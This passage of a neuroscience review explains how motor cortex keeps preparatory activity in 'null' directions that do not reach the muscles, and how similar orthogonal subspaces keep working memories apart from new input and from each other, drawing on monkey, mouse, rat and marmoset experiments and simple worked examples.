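$$\tau\frac{dp}{dt}=-p+s,\qquad \frac{dm}{dt}=Rm+g(t)\,Bp$$

Here $p$ is the position in the preparatory subspace, and $m$ is the position in the movement subspace. The input $s$ specifies the target, and $\tau$ sets how quickly $p$ responds. The matrix $R$ makes $m$ rotate. The matrix $B$ carries activity from one subspace to the other, but only when the gate $g(t)$ is 1.

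During the wait, the preparatory state $p$ settles at $s$, and $m$ stays at zero however large $p$ becomes because $g$ is 0. If the gate opens for a short time $\delta$, $m$ moves to roughly $\delta Bp$ and rotates from there. Doubling $p$ doubles the size of the movement activity, and changing the direction of $p$ changes where the rotation starts. If the gate closes too soon, $m$ barely moves from zero, and if the gate stays open too long, $p$ keeps driving the movement activity instead of only starting it.

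The researchers imposed this gate by hand. They did not know how a realistic network could switch so abruptly and still behave almost linearly during the movement, as motor cortex does.

*Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* explains how orthogonality could arise from the dynamics of a single recurrent network, whose neurons feed back onto each other. The modellers call a preparatory state "prospectively potent" if the network will turn it into muscle commands once movement begins, even though it has no effect on the muscles during preparation. In a network of 200 neurons, only about eight dimensions of the starting state had much effect on the later movement. The control inputs could focus on those dimensions without correcting errors elsewhere, so the network was ready to move after as little as 50 milliseconds.

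In this model, the orthogonality comes from amplification and stability together. At movement onset, the network amplifies its starting pattern. If activity grew only along the direction it already occupied, it would keep growing and the network would be unstable, so in a stable network activity has to shift into new directions as it grows. Networks built to test this produced the same movements without the growth, and their starting patterns overlapped more with movement activity.

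The other cause is the way preparation is controlled. Suppose the network is linear and $x$ is the difference between its activity and its resting activity. A constant input can bring it to the desired starting state, $x^*$, but on the way there its activity is:

$$x_{\text{prep}}(t)=x^*-x_{\text{move}}(t)$$

$x_{\text{move}}(t)$ is the activity the network would produce at time $t$ after being released from $x^*$. Preparatory activity is then a mirror image of movement activity, shifted by a constant, so it varies along the same directions. Feedback control breaks this symmetry by quickly removing errors along the prospectively potent directions. In the simulations, feedback gave a low alignment index, similar to that of the monkeys, whereas constant input gave an index close to chance.

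The modellers proposed that the feedback runs from cortex to thalamus and back. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, would let the loop operate during preparation and shut it off to start the movement.

### A link through imperfect orthogonality

In *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution*, Bachschmid-Romano, Hatsopoulos and colleagues (2023) proposed a different link, which depends on the subspaces not being quite orthogonal. Using recordings from monkeys, they described each neuron by its preferred reach direction and the strength of its tuning, both during preparation and during movement. The preferred directions in the two periods were moderately correlated (0.4). In the distribution they fitted, a neuron was about five times as likely to keep its preferred direction as to reverse it.

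They then built a network with Hebbian-like connections, which are stronger between neurons with similar tuning. A simplified calculation shows how the network's preparatory and movement patterns could be correlated but nearly orthogonal. If every neuron had equally strong cosine tuning, the fitted distribution would give a cosine of 1/3 between the two patterns for the same target, an angle of about 71 degrees. Each subspace would capture only 1/9 of the other's variance, the square of that cosine. The overlap falls further when tuning strength varies from neuron to neuron, as it did in the recordings.

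This small overlap is enough to carry the target's direction from preparation into movement. During preparation, an external input tuned to the target maintains the activity. During movement, recurrent connections maintain a new pattern, and its correlation with the preparatory pattern ensures that it represents the same target. The fitted networks needed no dedicated connection from the preparatory pattern to the movement pattern. If the two patterns had been exactly orthogonal, the correlation linking them would have disappeared.

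However, a network with no tuned recurrent connections, driven entirely by external inputs, reproduced the recordings almost as well. Bachschmid-Romano and colleagues preferred strong recurrent connections because they assumed that large external inputs would require more energy. The model's main prediction, which is easier to test, is that input to motor cortex should be specific to the target during preparation but should mostly carry information about when to move once the movement begins.

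### A trigger from the midbrain

In *A midbrain-thalamus-cortex circuit reorganizes cortical dynamics to initiate movement*, Inagaki, Chen and colleagues (2022) traced an input of this kind in mice. An object touching the whiskers signaled whether to lick left or right, and the mouse had to wait 1.2 seconds for a tone before licking. The researchers recorded more than 5,000 neurons in the part of motor cortex that controls these licks. They defined a planning direction, which separated left from right trials during the wait, and a command direction, which separated them after the tone. A third direction, the go direction, captured the change that followed the tone on both kinds of trial.

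The reorganisation of activity is a real finding, because the pattern of differences between left and right trials before the tone correlated only weakly with the pattern after it. The right angle between the planning and command directions is not a finding, because the analysis imposed it. Activity began to change along the go direction about 20 milliseconds after the tone, and along the command direction at about 30 milliseconds. The mouse began to move at 64 milliseconds.

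The signal reached the thalamus before the cortex, and silencing the cortex did not weaken the thalamic response. Midbrain neurons that project to the thalamus responded even earlier. They responded to the tone that the mouse had learned as its go cue but not to another tone that it had learned to ignore.

When the researchers stimulated these neurons' connections in the thalamus with a 5- or 10-millisecond flash of light, mice often licked without any tone. They licked in the direction they had planned, even when the light reached only one side of the brain. Stimulating one side of a motor area usually drives movement towards a particular side, so the flash seems to have triggered the planned movement rather than set its direction. Planning activity collapsed and command activity appeared, as they did after the tone. Disrupting the midbrain neurons while the tone played abolished both the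 cortical response and the licking.

Command activity on each trial depended on both the go activity and the planning activity, which is better evidence for a transfer than a prediction across averaged reach directions. When mice failed to respond, often because they were no longer thirsty, the go activity still appeared, but planning activity had been weak and no command followed. In another experiment, silencing the cortical neurons that send commands to the brainstem stopped the mice from licking. They licked in the correct direction once the silencing ended, so the plan had survived.

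The midbrain neurons also connect to other structures, and the cerebellum or basal ganglia may contribute to the trigger. The mouse results don't test the feedback loop that *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* proposes. In that model, withdrawing thalamic input starts a movement, whereas the mouse circuit sends a burst of activity through the thalamus. Both could happen, because the thalamic neurons that responded fastest to the tone were partly separate from those active during planning.

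In either account, the preparatory subspace is isolated from the muscles only temporarily. Permanent isolation would prevent premature movement but make the plan useless. The separation is useful because the brain can hold a plan without moving and then, on cue, allow it to affect the muscles.

### Other regions and other animals

*Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* looked for the same pattern in 15,406 units from 51 regions of the mouse brain. The mice watched moving stripes and licked when the stripes sped up. Before a lick, preparatory activity stayed mainly in the movement-null subspace in every region where the researchers could fit the movement dimensions well. Shortly after the lick began, activity switched to the movement subspace almost simultaneously across the brain, and activity in the null subspace fell sharply.

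The switch came later than in Inagaki and colleagues' experiment, where command activity preceded the movement. In many regions, the switch may therefore reflect a movement already under way rather than the command that started it. Simultaneous switching does not show that every region helps to trigger the lick.

The null subspace carried visual evidence as well as motor plans. In the regions that combined this evidence over time, responses to brief increases in the stripes' speed lay along the same direction as preparatory activity. Separating these signals would have served no purpose, because the evidence was supposed to drive the plan. The contribution from neurons that responded to the stripes also collapsed once the mouse licked, which would allow the next decision to start afresh.

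The University of Freiburg's *From Planning to Action* (2026) describes a possible circuit for the switch in rats. The rats held a lever until it vibrated, then let go. During planning, premotor neurons communicated with both excitatory and inhibitory neurons in M1. Before the movement, activity shifted to premotor neurons that communicate mainly with excitatory ones. Balanced excitation and inhibition could change which M1 neurons are active without raising the area's total output, so this balance could explain null activity during the wait.

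The researchers call this the switching population hypothesis and propose that it replace the two dominant explanations. It gives particular cells a larger role than the monkey results suggest, since Elsayed and colleagues found few neurons that were active in only one period. But they grouped neurons by when they fired, while the rat study grouped them by what they connect to. A shift in activity between groups of neurons with different connections could still appear as a change of direction in population activity.

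### Different skills, same force

Separation also occurs between different ways of producing a movement. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys to push forward on a fixed handle. The force controlled the height of an icon on a screen, and the monkeys used the icon to follow a scrolling path of dots. Some paths were flat or rose slowly, and others went up and down up to three times a second. The monkeys appeared to correct their errors continuously on slow paths but to rely more on a learned pattern on fast ones. The researchers call these abilities subskills.

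Although all the forces pointed in the same direction, activity in motor cortex was high-dimensional. Capturing 90% of the variance took more than 75 dimensions in recordings of 1,257 and 864 motor cortex neurons, compared with four for the spinal neurons that drive the muscles. The alignment index between slow ramps and slow waves was 0.81 in both monkeys, but between steady forces and fast waves it was only 0.14 and 0.35.

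A network's current activity helps determine what it does next, which is a reason to keep subskills apart. If two subskills started from the same state, but one required activity to rise and the other required it to fall, the network could not do both without a different input. Moving one subskill to another part of the activity space removes the conflict. The same reasoning applies to preparation, when activity has to hold a plan, and movement, when it has to change quickly.

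The monkeys also learned an inverted version in which pushing harder moved the icon down. The researchers turned the paths upside down too, so the task required the same forces as before. Neural activity traced similar shapes in the two versions, but in different places and along different, though not orthogonal, dimensions. The researchers couldn't rule out an effect of the altered display, but considered it unlikely. Making one monkey push up to 67% harder for the same icon height changed the activity much less than the inversion did, even though the forces differed more.

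Some of these subspaces overlap more than those for preparation and movement. The alignment index between groups of force patterns averaged 0.41 in one monkey and 0.51 in the other, and similar tasks reused many dimensions. Two tasks can also share an output even when their activity overlaps little overall. A single readout direction predicted force accurately in both the normal and inverted tasks, yet in the original task the force readout captured at most 13% of the population's variance in one monkey and 7% in the other. An index based on the highest-variance directions could therefore miss much of the activity that drives the muscles.

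## Whether null directions are isolated: known readouts and direct perturbations

Most of the evidence for null directions so far depends on regression weights. Lebedev objected that these weights may not match the real connections. Regression cannot distinguish a neuron that drives a muscle from one that only carries a copy of the driving signal.

Suppose neuron 1 drives a muscle with a weight of 1, while neuron 2 has no connection to the muscle but always fires at the same rate as neuron 1. The true readout is (1, 0). Because the two rates are equal, any pair of weights that sums to 1 predicts the muscle's activity perfectly. Minimum-norm regression, a standard way to choose among equally good fits, picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares, (0.5, 0.5). Under those weights, (1, −1) is a null direction.

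If an experimenter stimulates the neurons and changes their rates from (10, 10) to (14, 6), the estimated weights predict that the muscle's input will stay at 10, but it rises to 14. The true null direction is (0, 1), 45 degrees from the estimated one. More recordings would not correct the error as long as neuron 2 always fired at the same rate as neuron 1. Researchers also often reduce their data to the highest-variance dimensions before fitting the weights, which would discard small, occasional differences between the two neurons. A probe trained on a language model's activations can go wrong in the same way.

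The arm's stillness during preparation does not establish that the neurons' effects on the muscle cancel. Suppose neuron 2 copies neuron 1 only during movement, and a gate blocks the muscle's input during preparation. If preparation changed the rates by (4, −4), the two changes would cancel exactly under the estimated weights, even though the gate was blocking an input of 4.

Interactions between cortical regions raise a similar problem. Saiki-Ishikawa and colleagues (2024) concluded that the regions of motor cortex form a hierarchy that firing patterns alone may not reveal. In network models fitted to their data, the regions received similar amounts of input from each other but differed in how much they depended on it.

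### Readouts set by the experimenter

A brain-machine interface removes the doubt about the weights because the experimenters choose them. Electrodes record a group of neurons, and a computer turns a weighted sum of their activity into the movement of a cursor, so the experimenters know exactly which patterns move the cursor. If they chose (0.5, 0.5) in the example above, (1, −1) would be null for the cursor, whatever the neurons' connections to the muscles.

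Stavisky, Kao and colleagues (2017), in *Motor Cortical Visuomotor Feedback Activity Is Initially Isolated from Downstream Targets*, studied how monkeys respond when they see that something has disturbed a movement. The animals made some movements with the arm and others through an interface. In the interface experiments, the response to the disturbance was at first confined to patterns that cancelled at the readout, and it entered the potent dimensions only later. Null activity can therefore appear in the middle of a movement, while the same neurons are controlling the cursor, as well as when an animal is waiting for a cue.

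Some of this isolation would occur by chance. If an interface reads two outputs from a hundred neurons, a randomly chosen direction has on average only 2% of its squared length in the potent dimensions. If activity is confined to ten dimensions that include the two potent ones, the average is 20%. A new visual signal would therefore be mostly null even if nothing steered it away from the readout. Stavisky and colleagues gave the circuit's large null space as one reason the mechanism works. Chance does not explain how the circuit then changed activity in the potent dimensions strongly enough to correct the movement.

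The finding matters for prosthetic limbs because, according to Stanford Engineering's *Did something jostle my arm?*, engineers had worried that the brain's earliest responses to a knock would reach the decoder and make an artificial arm move erratically. Sergey Stavisky compared the null space to a scratch pad for a rough draft that nobody else sees.

In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, Hennig and colleagues also used an interface, but to study how freely the brain can use null dimensions. They recorded 85 to 94 units in the motor cortex of each of three monkeys and found the ten dimensions that captured most of the units' shared activity. Two of these dimensions set the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity, and the other eight were null.

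In each session, the monkeys first used an intuitive mapping from activity to cursor movement and then learned a second mapping, which read out a different two of the same ten dimensions. The researchers used activity from the first mapping to predict how null activity would be distributed under the second, for each of eight directions of cursor movement. They compared several hypotheses, scoring a perfect prediction as 0% error and a complete mismatch as 100%.

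| Hypothesis about null activity under the second mapping | Average error |
|---|---|
| The brain uses the fewest spikes that will move the cursor correctly | 73.2% |
| Any value within the neurons' normal range is equally likely | 56.6% |
| Activity stays as close as possible to a fixed baseline pattern | 30.9% |
| Null activity varies as it did under the first mapping, regardless of what the cursor is doing | 23.8% |
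| The monkey reuses its old pattern for each cursor direction and corrects only the potent part | 17.4% |
| Each potent pattern comes with the same distribution of null activity as before | 13.4% |

The last hypothesis had the lowest error in 41 of 42 sessions. Even a perfect hypothesis would have had an error of about 6.7% because the data were limited, so some structure remained unexplained.

A stricter test used the two dimensions that had controlled the cursor under the first mapping but became null under the second. Variance along them decreased only slightly. It should have fallen sharply if the brain avoided unnecessary spikes, or risen if the brain stopped correcting errors that no longer mattered. Variance also changed little in dimensions that went from null to potent.

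Null activity was therefore coupled to potent activity. In a two-neuron version, suppose that the null value falls between 4 and 8 whenever the potent value is 20, and between −2 and 2 whenever the potent value is 10. The circuit could not hold a null value of 6 while the potent value was 10, even though that null value would not change the readout. Orthogonality to the readout doesn't guarantee that the network can produce every combination of null and potent values.

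The result limits the null space's capacity without reducing it to zero. The hypothesis predicts a range of null values for each potent value, and the brain could still use variation within that range. The task also gave the monkeys no reason to produce particular activity in the null dimensions, and they practised the second mapping for only part of a session. Longer training that rewarded particular null patterns might weaken the coupling between null and potent activity. The result doesn't contradict Stavisky and colleagues, since a brief null response after an unexpected disturbance would make up a small part of a distribution pooled over whole trials.

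In *Null Ain't Dull*, Kao and Hennequin suggested why the coupling might exist. They treated motor cortex as a system that other brain areas have to steer, just as motor cortex steers the muscles. Because of its internal connections, some activity patterns take less energy to produce than others. If the steering input has limited energy, activity will stay within the same set of patterns whichever direction the experimenter chooses as potent. They illustrated this with a model of one excitatory and one inhibitory population.

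In this account, an energy limit can hold even though the hypothesis of fewest spikes failed so badly, because the limit applies to the input that steers motor cortex, and a small input can produce many spikes if the network amplifies it. The commentary did not fit its model to the monkeys' data, so it shows only that the explanation is possible. The commentary also suggests that null activity is part of how the network generates the right potent activity. If so, a brain could not simply clear the null dimensions and use them for something else.

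### Silencing motor cortex in climbing mice

Researchers know the readout of a brain-computer interface exactly, but that readout is artificial. To learn about the natural readout, they have to perturb cortex and measure how the muscles respond. Earlier work had already found a real counterpart of the copying neuron in mice. Researchers could decode muscle activity from motor cortex during movements that motor cortex was not directly driving.

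In *A distinct neural activity subspace for direct motor cortical influence on muscles*, Koh, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained mice to climb handholds on a rotating wheel. The handholds on the right shifted to random positions before each pass, so the mice could not rely on a fixed routine. At random moments, the researchers shone light on the forelimb area of cortex for 25 milliseconds. The light excited inhibitory neurons, which cut activity in the deep layers by about half within 7 milliseconds and by at least 90% within 20.

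Muscle activity began to change about 10 milliseconds after the light came on. The researchers measured the effect over the first 20 milliseconds, so changes in planning or sensory feedback had little time to contribute. Across eight mice, they compared 9,029 silencing trials with 18,397 control trials and sorted them by the activity of four forelimb muscles at the time.

Cortex influenced the muscles only some of the time. Silencing it had an effect in an estimated 73% of muscle states for the wrist extensor, 62% for the elbow flexor, 37% for the wrist flexor and 22% for the elbow extensor. The size of the effect correlated only weakly with how active the muscle was (median 0.22), so a cortical signal that resembled muscle activity would be a poor guide to when cortex was affecting the muscle.

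The researchers then recorded 366 to 684 units per mouse in three of the mice. They looked for combinations of neurons whose activity rose and fell across muscle states in step with the effect of silencing, and called the resulting directions the influence subspace. They found two more subspaces in the same way, one matched to muscle activity and one to the limb's position.

The influence and muscle subspaces overlapped by 0.34 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was more than chance. Two estimates of the influence subspace, made from separate halves of the trials, overlapped by at least 0.97, so noise cannot explain why the influence and muscle subspaces overlapped so much less. The influence subspace overlapped with the limb-position subspace by only 0.017 to 0.025, about the level expected by chance.

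If the influence subspace is the true readout, a regression on muscle activity would have missed much of it in these animals. Animals can still climb after large lesions to motor cortex, so other structures must produce much of the muscle activity, and cortical activity may simply track it. The error may be smaller in monkeys reaching for targets if cortex drives more of that movement, because its signals should then match muscle activity more closely.

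The influence subspace also has a weakness, because the researchers found it by correlation. They silenced the whole forelimb area rather than one direction of activity at a time, and recorded the neurons in later sessions. If the spinal cord responded twice as strongly to cortex when the elbow was bent, silencing cortex would have twice the effect in that posture, and any cortical neuron that merely signaled a bent elbow would appear to belong to the influence subspace. The copied-signal problem returns, although the signal that neurons might be copying is now much closer to a causal effect.

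A later version of the study, *Selective direct motor cortical influence during naturalistic climbing in mice*, describes the influence components as partly different from the muscle components and almost completely different from the limb-position components. It also reports that cortex mostly activates particular muscles and less often activates or suppresses the muscles that oppose them.

The readout may also change with the behaviour. *Interactions between motor cortical forelimb regions and their influence on muscles reorganize* finds that motor cortical regions influence muscles differently during reaching and climbing. Weights fitted to one behaviour may therefore give the wrong null space for the other, even if they capture causal effects.

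### Large disturbances that leave a reach unchanged

In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O’Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022) took the opposite approach and excited motor cortex. In two monkeys, they shone light on neurons in M1 or premotor cortex for 200 milliseconds at different stages of a delayed reach. The light moved the population activity vector further than the largest distance between any two states it visited in normal trials. Yet the reaches did not change, apart from a modest delay in starting when the light hit premotor cortex at the go cue. The displacement faded soon after the light went off.

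The light shifted neural activity along the main directions used in normal reaching by more than expected by chance, so it had not simply pushed activity into directions that reaching never uses. If the main directions controlled the reach, the hand should have gone off course.

To explain why it did not, the researchers built networks of 1,500 to 2,500 excitatory and inhibitory units. A two-unit version shows how a large displacement can disappear. Let $e$ be the change in the excitatory unit's activity and $i$ the change in the inhibitory unit's, and suppose that at each time step

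$$\begin{pmatrix} e_{t+1}\\ i_{t+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\3&-3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} e_t\\ i_t\end{pmatrix}$$

The excitatory unit raises both activities, and the inhibitory unit lowers both by the same amount. A push of (1, 0) becomes (3, 3) one step later, which is more than four times as long. One step after that, excitation and inhibition cancel, and the activity returns to (0, 0).

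The large networks also contained a small subspace, with one dimension for every hundred units, whose activity determined how the reach would unfold. On average, only 1% of a random push's squared length, or about a tenth of its length, lies in such a subspace. The rest of the push grows briefly and fades. Normal reaching activity also excites both kinds of unit together, which adds variance along a direction that hardly affects what happens next.

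The researchers fitted these networks only to trials without stimulation, but the networks also reproduced the main features of the response to light. This result supports the networks better than a fit to the stimulation data would have. A simpler model without separate excitatory and inhibitory units predicted that the displacement would fade slowly, and it matched the recordings only after the researchers included stimulated trials in the fit.

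Electrical stimulation had different effects. In two other monkeys, it sometimes deflected the hand mid-reach, mainly when the researchers stimulated M1. Like the light, it shifted activity substantially, but it often also made the patterns for different reaches more alike. The researchers measured this by dividing the variance between the patterns during stimulation by the normal variance. A ratio of 0.64, for example, would mean that the patterns were 80% as far apart as usual.

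The hand's velocity changed more when the patterns converged more. Convergence explained 63% of the variation in this effect across M1 stimulation sessions, but the size of the overall shift did not predict it. A shift that moves every pattern by the same amount preserves the differences between a leftward and a rightward reach, while convergence removes some of them. The effects of convergence on neural activity lasted for hundreds of milliseconds.

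The relationship is a correlation based on about a dozen sessions, and in premotor cortex the trend was weaker and not significant. Electrical current activates axons as well as cell bodies, so at some sites it might have sent a signal straight to the spinal cord while also disrupting the local patterns. The experiments with light don't have this ambiguity, but they show only that cortex tolerates large disturbances in more or less random directions. It could still be very sensitive to a small disturbance in a particular direction.

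### Where null signals disappear

If preparatory activity cancels out before it reaches the muscles, cortex could be responsible, by sending only potent activity to the brainstem and spinal cord. Inagaki and colleagues gave a reason to expect this. To stop mice from licking, they silenced cortical neurons that project to the medulla, a part of the brainstem that controls the mouth and tongue. Earlier recordings had found that these neurons contribute disproportionately to command activity.

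*Mapping neural subspace dynamics onto the structure of the mouse descending motor system*, a preprint from October 2025, tested the idea by recording from this cell type during a similar licking task. The neurons had both null and potent activity, in proportions that the researchers could not distinguish from those in motor cortex as a whole. Circuits in the medulla kept some of the null signals and filtered out others. Both sets of findings can hold, because a cell type can carry a lot of command activity as well as null activity. But these cells' special connections do not, by themselves, keep null activity inside cortex.

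Two successive readouts can describe this arrangement. Let the medulla receive $z = W_1x$ from cortex, and let the muscles receive $y = W_2z$ from the medulla, so that $y = W_2W_1x$. Any pattern that is null for the medulla is also null for the muscles along this route, but a pattern that is null for the muscles need not be null for the medulla. For example, if the medulla receives the rates of two neurons separately and a muscle receives their sum, a change of (4, −4) reaches the medulla in full and cancels only at the muscle.

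A signal that is null for the tongue can therefore still affect neurons in the medulla. Those neurons might use it to prepare the lick, or pass it to targets the experimenters did not record. It is reasonable to describe the signal as isolated from behaviour, but not as confined to cortex.

The closest thing to a direct measurement of cancellation comes from the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps adjust movements. Null-space theory implies that many spikes have no effect on behaviour except to cancel the effects of other spikes. To test this, Fakharian, Shoup and colleagues (2025) recorded 520 Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, while marmosets made saccades (*A vector calculus for neural computation in the cerebellum*).

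The researchers used natural pauses in each cell's firing to estimate its weights, without fitting its firing to the movement. About once a second, at irregular times, an input called a climbing fibre triggers a distinctive spike in a Purkinje cell and briefly pauses its ordinary spikes. The researchers compared saccades that had the same start and target, with and without such a pause. The pause pulled the eyes slightly off course, on average along the direction to which that cell's climbing fibre responded most strongly. When two cells paused together, the pull matched the sum of their separate effects.

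They then used the weights to add up the effects of ordinary spikes across the whole population. Suppose that each spike in one cell pulls the eyes by (1, 1) and each spike in another pulls them by (1, −1). If both cells fire ten spikes, the total is (20, 0), and the vertical effects cancel. The recordings showed the same kind of cancellation at right angles to the saccade. Individual cells also kept firing at altered rates long after the eyes had stopped, but their combined effect along the saccade's direction returned to zero as the movement ended.

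The cancellation at right angles depends partly on the assumption that the real population covers all directions evenly. To correct for uneven sampling, the researchers treated every cell as if it had copies facing eight evenly spaced directions. Each cell's firing was, on average, symmetrical around its preferred direction, so adding the copies was enough to make the sideways effects cancel. The cancellation after the saccade is stronger evidence, because sideways symmetry would not produce it. It requires a cell's firing to become the same for saccades towards and away from its preferred direction.

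The weights are also approximate in other ways. The researchers measured the direction of each cell's effect from the eye movements, but estimated its strength from how selectively the climbing fibre responded. Saccades drifted further off course when more selective cells paused, which supports this estimate in general but doesn't confirm the value for each cell. Climbing-fibre inputs also tend to reach neighbouring cells together, so each measured effect probably came from a small group of cells. Even so, the weights came from interrupting the cells' output, which makes them much less vulnerable to the copied-signal problem than weights from regression.

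### Null for which reader, for how long and for how large a push

The cursor, medulla, muscles and eyes each define their own null space, and activity that starts in one can leave it. A more complete definition of a null direction has to include the reader, the time and the size of the disturbance. Let $x_t(a)$ be the population activity at a time $t$ after a push of size $a$ along some direction. The direction is null for the readout $W$ if

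$$\lVert Wx_t(a)-Wx_t(0)\rVert\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all } 0\le t\le T \text{ and } |a|\le r$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in the output that counts as negligible, $T$ is how long the isolation has to last, and $r$ is the largest perturbation it has to withstand. The null space of a matrix is the special case where $T$ and $\varepsilon$ are both zero.

An interface guarantees that special case for the cursor, but the guarantee does not cover what happens once the neurons' connections have acted on the activity. For preparation, $T$ needs to last only until the go cue. In the experiments with light, $r$ was very large and the reach stayed on course for the rest of the trial, but the researchers could not choose the direction of the perturbation.

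None of these experiments perturbed cortical activity equally strongly along an estimated null direction and a potent one. That comparison would test the two-neuron example directly. If the estimated weights are right, only the potent perturbation should move the limb at first, and the delay before any movement after the null perturbation would show how quickly the network carries activity from the null subspace to the potent one. If both perturbations moved the limb immediately, the supposed null direction would be an artefact of copied signals.

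## Keeping memories apart from new input and from each other

A motor plan has to stay isolated only until the go cue, but a memory may have to survive many new inputs to the same neurons. When a mouse hears two sounds in quick succession, the second can activate neurons in auditory cortex that still encode the first, overwriting the memory of it.

How much damage a new input does depends on its size and direction. Let the unit vector $m$ be the direction along which a reader recovers the memory, and let a new stimulus shift the population activity by $s$. The value that the reader recovers then changes by

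$$m\cdot s=\lVert s\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. A circuit can protect the memory by responding less to the stimulus, which shrinks $s$, or by bringing $\theta$ closer to 90 degrees.

### Rotating a memory away from the next sound

For *Rotational Dynamics Reduce Interference Between Sensory and Memory Representations* (preprint 2019, journal version 2021), Libby and Buschman recorded 522 neurons in the auditory cortex of seven mice. The mice had no task and heard 1,500 sequences of four short chords a day for four days. Each sequence began with chords A and B or with X and Y. Chord C usually followed A and B, and a different chord, C*, usually followed X and Y, but the researchers swapped C and C* on 20% of trials.

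For each pair of alternatives, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell the two chords apart and took the direction it relied on as the encoding axis. On the first day, the axis for A versus X was 94 degrees from the axis for C versus C*. By the fourth day the angle had fallen to 77 degrees, so hearing A also pushed activity towards the pattern for C. This alignment would help a mouse predict the next chord, but it also allowed a later chord to disrupt the memory of an earlier one. When C* unexpectedly followed A, activity along the A/X axis crossed to the side that normally indicated X.

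Information about the first chord survived along a different direction. A second classifier distinguished A from X while the third chord was playing, and on the fourth day its axis, the memory axis, was 94 degrees from the C/C* axis. Along the memory axis, an unexpected third chord did not overwrite information about the first.

The direction changed because "stable" neurons kept their preference for A or X throughout the sequence, while "switching" neurons reversed theirs. Suppose a stable neuron and a switching neuron both start out firing one unit more for A than for X, so the difference between their responses to the two chords is (1, 1). By the third chord the switching neuron has reversed, and the difference is (1, −1), at right angles to the original. If C* now pushes activity partly along (1, 1), that part of the push doesn't change the memory. Quanta Magazine's *The brain rotates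 memories to save them from new sensations* (2021) reports that, in the researchers' models, this mix of stable and switching neurons needed fewer neurons and less energy than the alternatives.

An exact right angle requires stable and switching neurons to contribute equally. In the recordings, 40% of neurons were stable, 13% were switching, and the rest had no significant preference. If all the selective neurons had weights of equal size, the code would rotate by only about 59 degrees. The real weights changed in size from neuron to neuron, which would bring the angle closer to 90 degrees.

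Unrelated directions tend to be perpendicular, so the 94-degree angle between the memory axis and the C/C* axis is weaker evidence than it seems. Experience also drew the two sensory axes together without drawing in the memory axis, which is more informative. The analysis may also have favoured a right angle, because the researchers trained the memory classifier on equal numbers of all four sequences, and any sensitivity to C and C* would have made it less accurate.

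If every neuron switched, the code would turn by 180 degrees instead of 90. *Neural codes track prior events in a narrative and predict subsequent memory* (Collin, Kempner and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier human studies that found such a "photo negative" for items in memory that were not currently relevant. A reversed code helps distinguish past from present, but it doesn't isolate the memory from new input. The patterns (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on the same line, so a new stimulus along that line would change the memory by the full size of the stimulus.

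### A subspace for each position in a sequence

Memories can also interfere with one another. In the 2022 study *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex*, Xie, Hu and colleagues showed two monkeys sequences of two or three locations, drawn from six on a ring. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, the monkeys had to look at the locations in the same order. During the task, the researchers imaged 5,325 neurons in lateral prefrontal cortex, using a fluorescent protein that brightens when a cell is active.

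They estimated how each neuron responded to each location at each position in the sequence, then applied PCA to each position separately. Each position had its own plane, in which the six locations formed a ring like the one on the screen. The planes were nearly orthogonal, and activity during the delay was close to a sum of three parts:

$$x\approx\lambda_1Q_1z_a+\lambda_2Q_2z_b+\lambda_3Q_3z_c$$

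Here $z_a$, $z_b$ and $z_c$ are the points on a common ring that represent the three remembered locations. The matrix $Q_r$ maps the ring into the plane for position $r$, and $\lambda_r$ sets the ring's size, which shrank from the first position to the third. If the planes are orthogonal, projecting $x$ onto the first plane recovers the first location, whatever the other two are.

About a third of the neurons contributed to each plane, and many contributed to more than one. Some preferred different locations at different positions in the sequence. One neuron, for example, responded most to location 6 when it came first but to locations 3 and 4 when they came third.

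Decoders trained on two-item sequences worked on three-item sequences, and vice versa. They also worked on trials with mistakes, for the items the monkey recalled correctly. If a monkey recalled 1-3-6 as 2-3-5, for example, the code for the second location could still be intact. One memory can therefore fail while the others survive, although these results did not hold in every patch of cortex that the researchers imaged.

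Keeping a separate subspace for each position also lets the brain rearrange a sequence. In *Mental programming of spatial sequences in working memory*, Tian, Chen and colleagues had monkeys sort remembered locations into forward or backward order. Items stayed in their subspaces or moved between them depending on the cue, and two temporary subspaces appeared during the operation. The extra space would be useful because swapping the contents of two stores without losing either usually requires a third.

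Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues (2026), in *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, reproduced the near-orthogonal planes with a model that infers all the steps of a plan at once. But much of the model's orthogonality follows from its design, because it has a separate copy of its neurons for each step, whereas the monkeys' planes shared neurons. Such subspaces also don't have to be independent. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* cites evidence that neurons representing different future steps have correlated activity that reflects the structure of the task, even during rest. Some dependence is useful in planning, because an animal's present position limits where it can go next.

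The planes in Xie and colleagues' data still overlapped slightly, and the pattern of overlap resembled the pattern of the monkeys' mistakes. Planes for neighbouring positions overlapped more than those for the first and third, and the second and third overlapped more than the first and second. The monkeys mostly confused the order of neighbouring items, and did so more often later in the sequence. Xie and colleagues proposed that the overlap causes the confusion. The match is suggestive, but later items also had weaker codes, which could produce more mistakes even if the overlap had no effect.

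The rings almost disappeared on error trials. Either the memory had faded or the monkey clearly remembered the wrong location. Clear memories of the wrong location would also average out to almost nothing when trials are grouped by the location shown. Grouping the same trials by the location the monkey chose would help separate the two explanations.

In *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that spikes were related to the phase of theta waves, a slow rhythm in the cortex, in a way specific to each position's subspace. Errors also coincided with a breakdown in this relationship, but the finding doesn't establish whether the breakdown caused them.

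### Selecting one memory for a response

A circuit that stores two colours separately and has to report either one would need a readout for each and a way to choose between them. Matthew Panichello and Timothy Buschman studied how monkeys make this selection. The monkeys remembered the colours of two squares, saw a cue for one of them, waited again, and then looked at the matching colour on a wheel. *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity* (Piwek, Stokes and Summerfield, 2023) describes and models the experiment.

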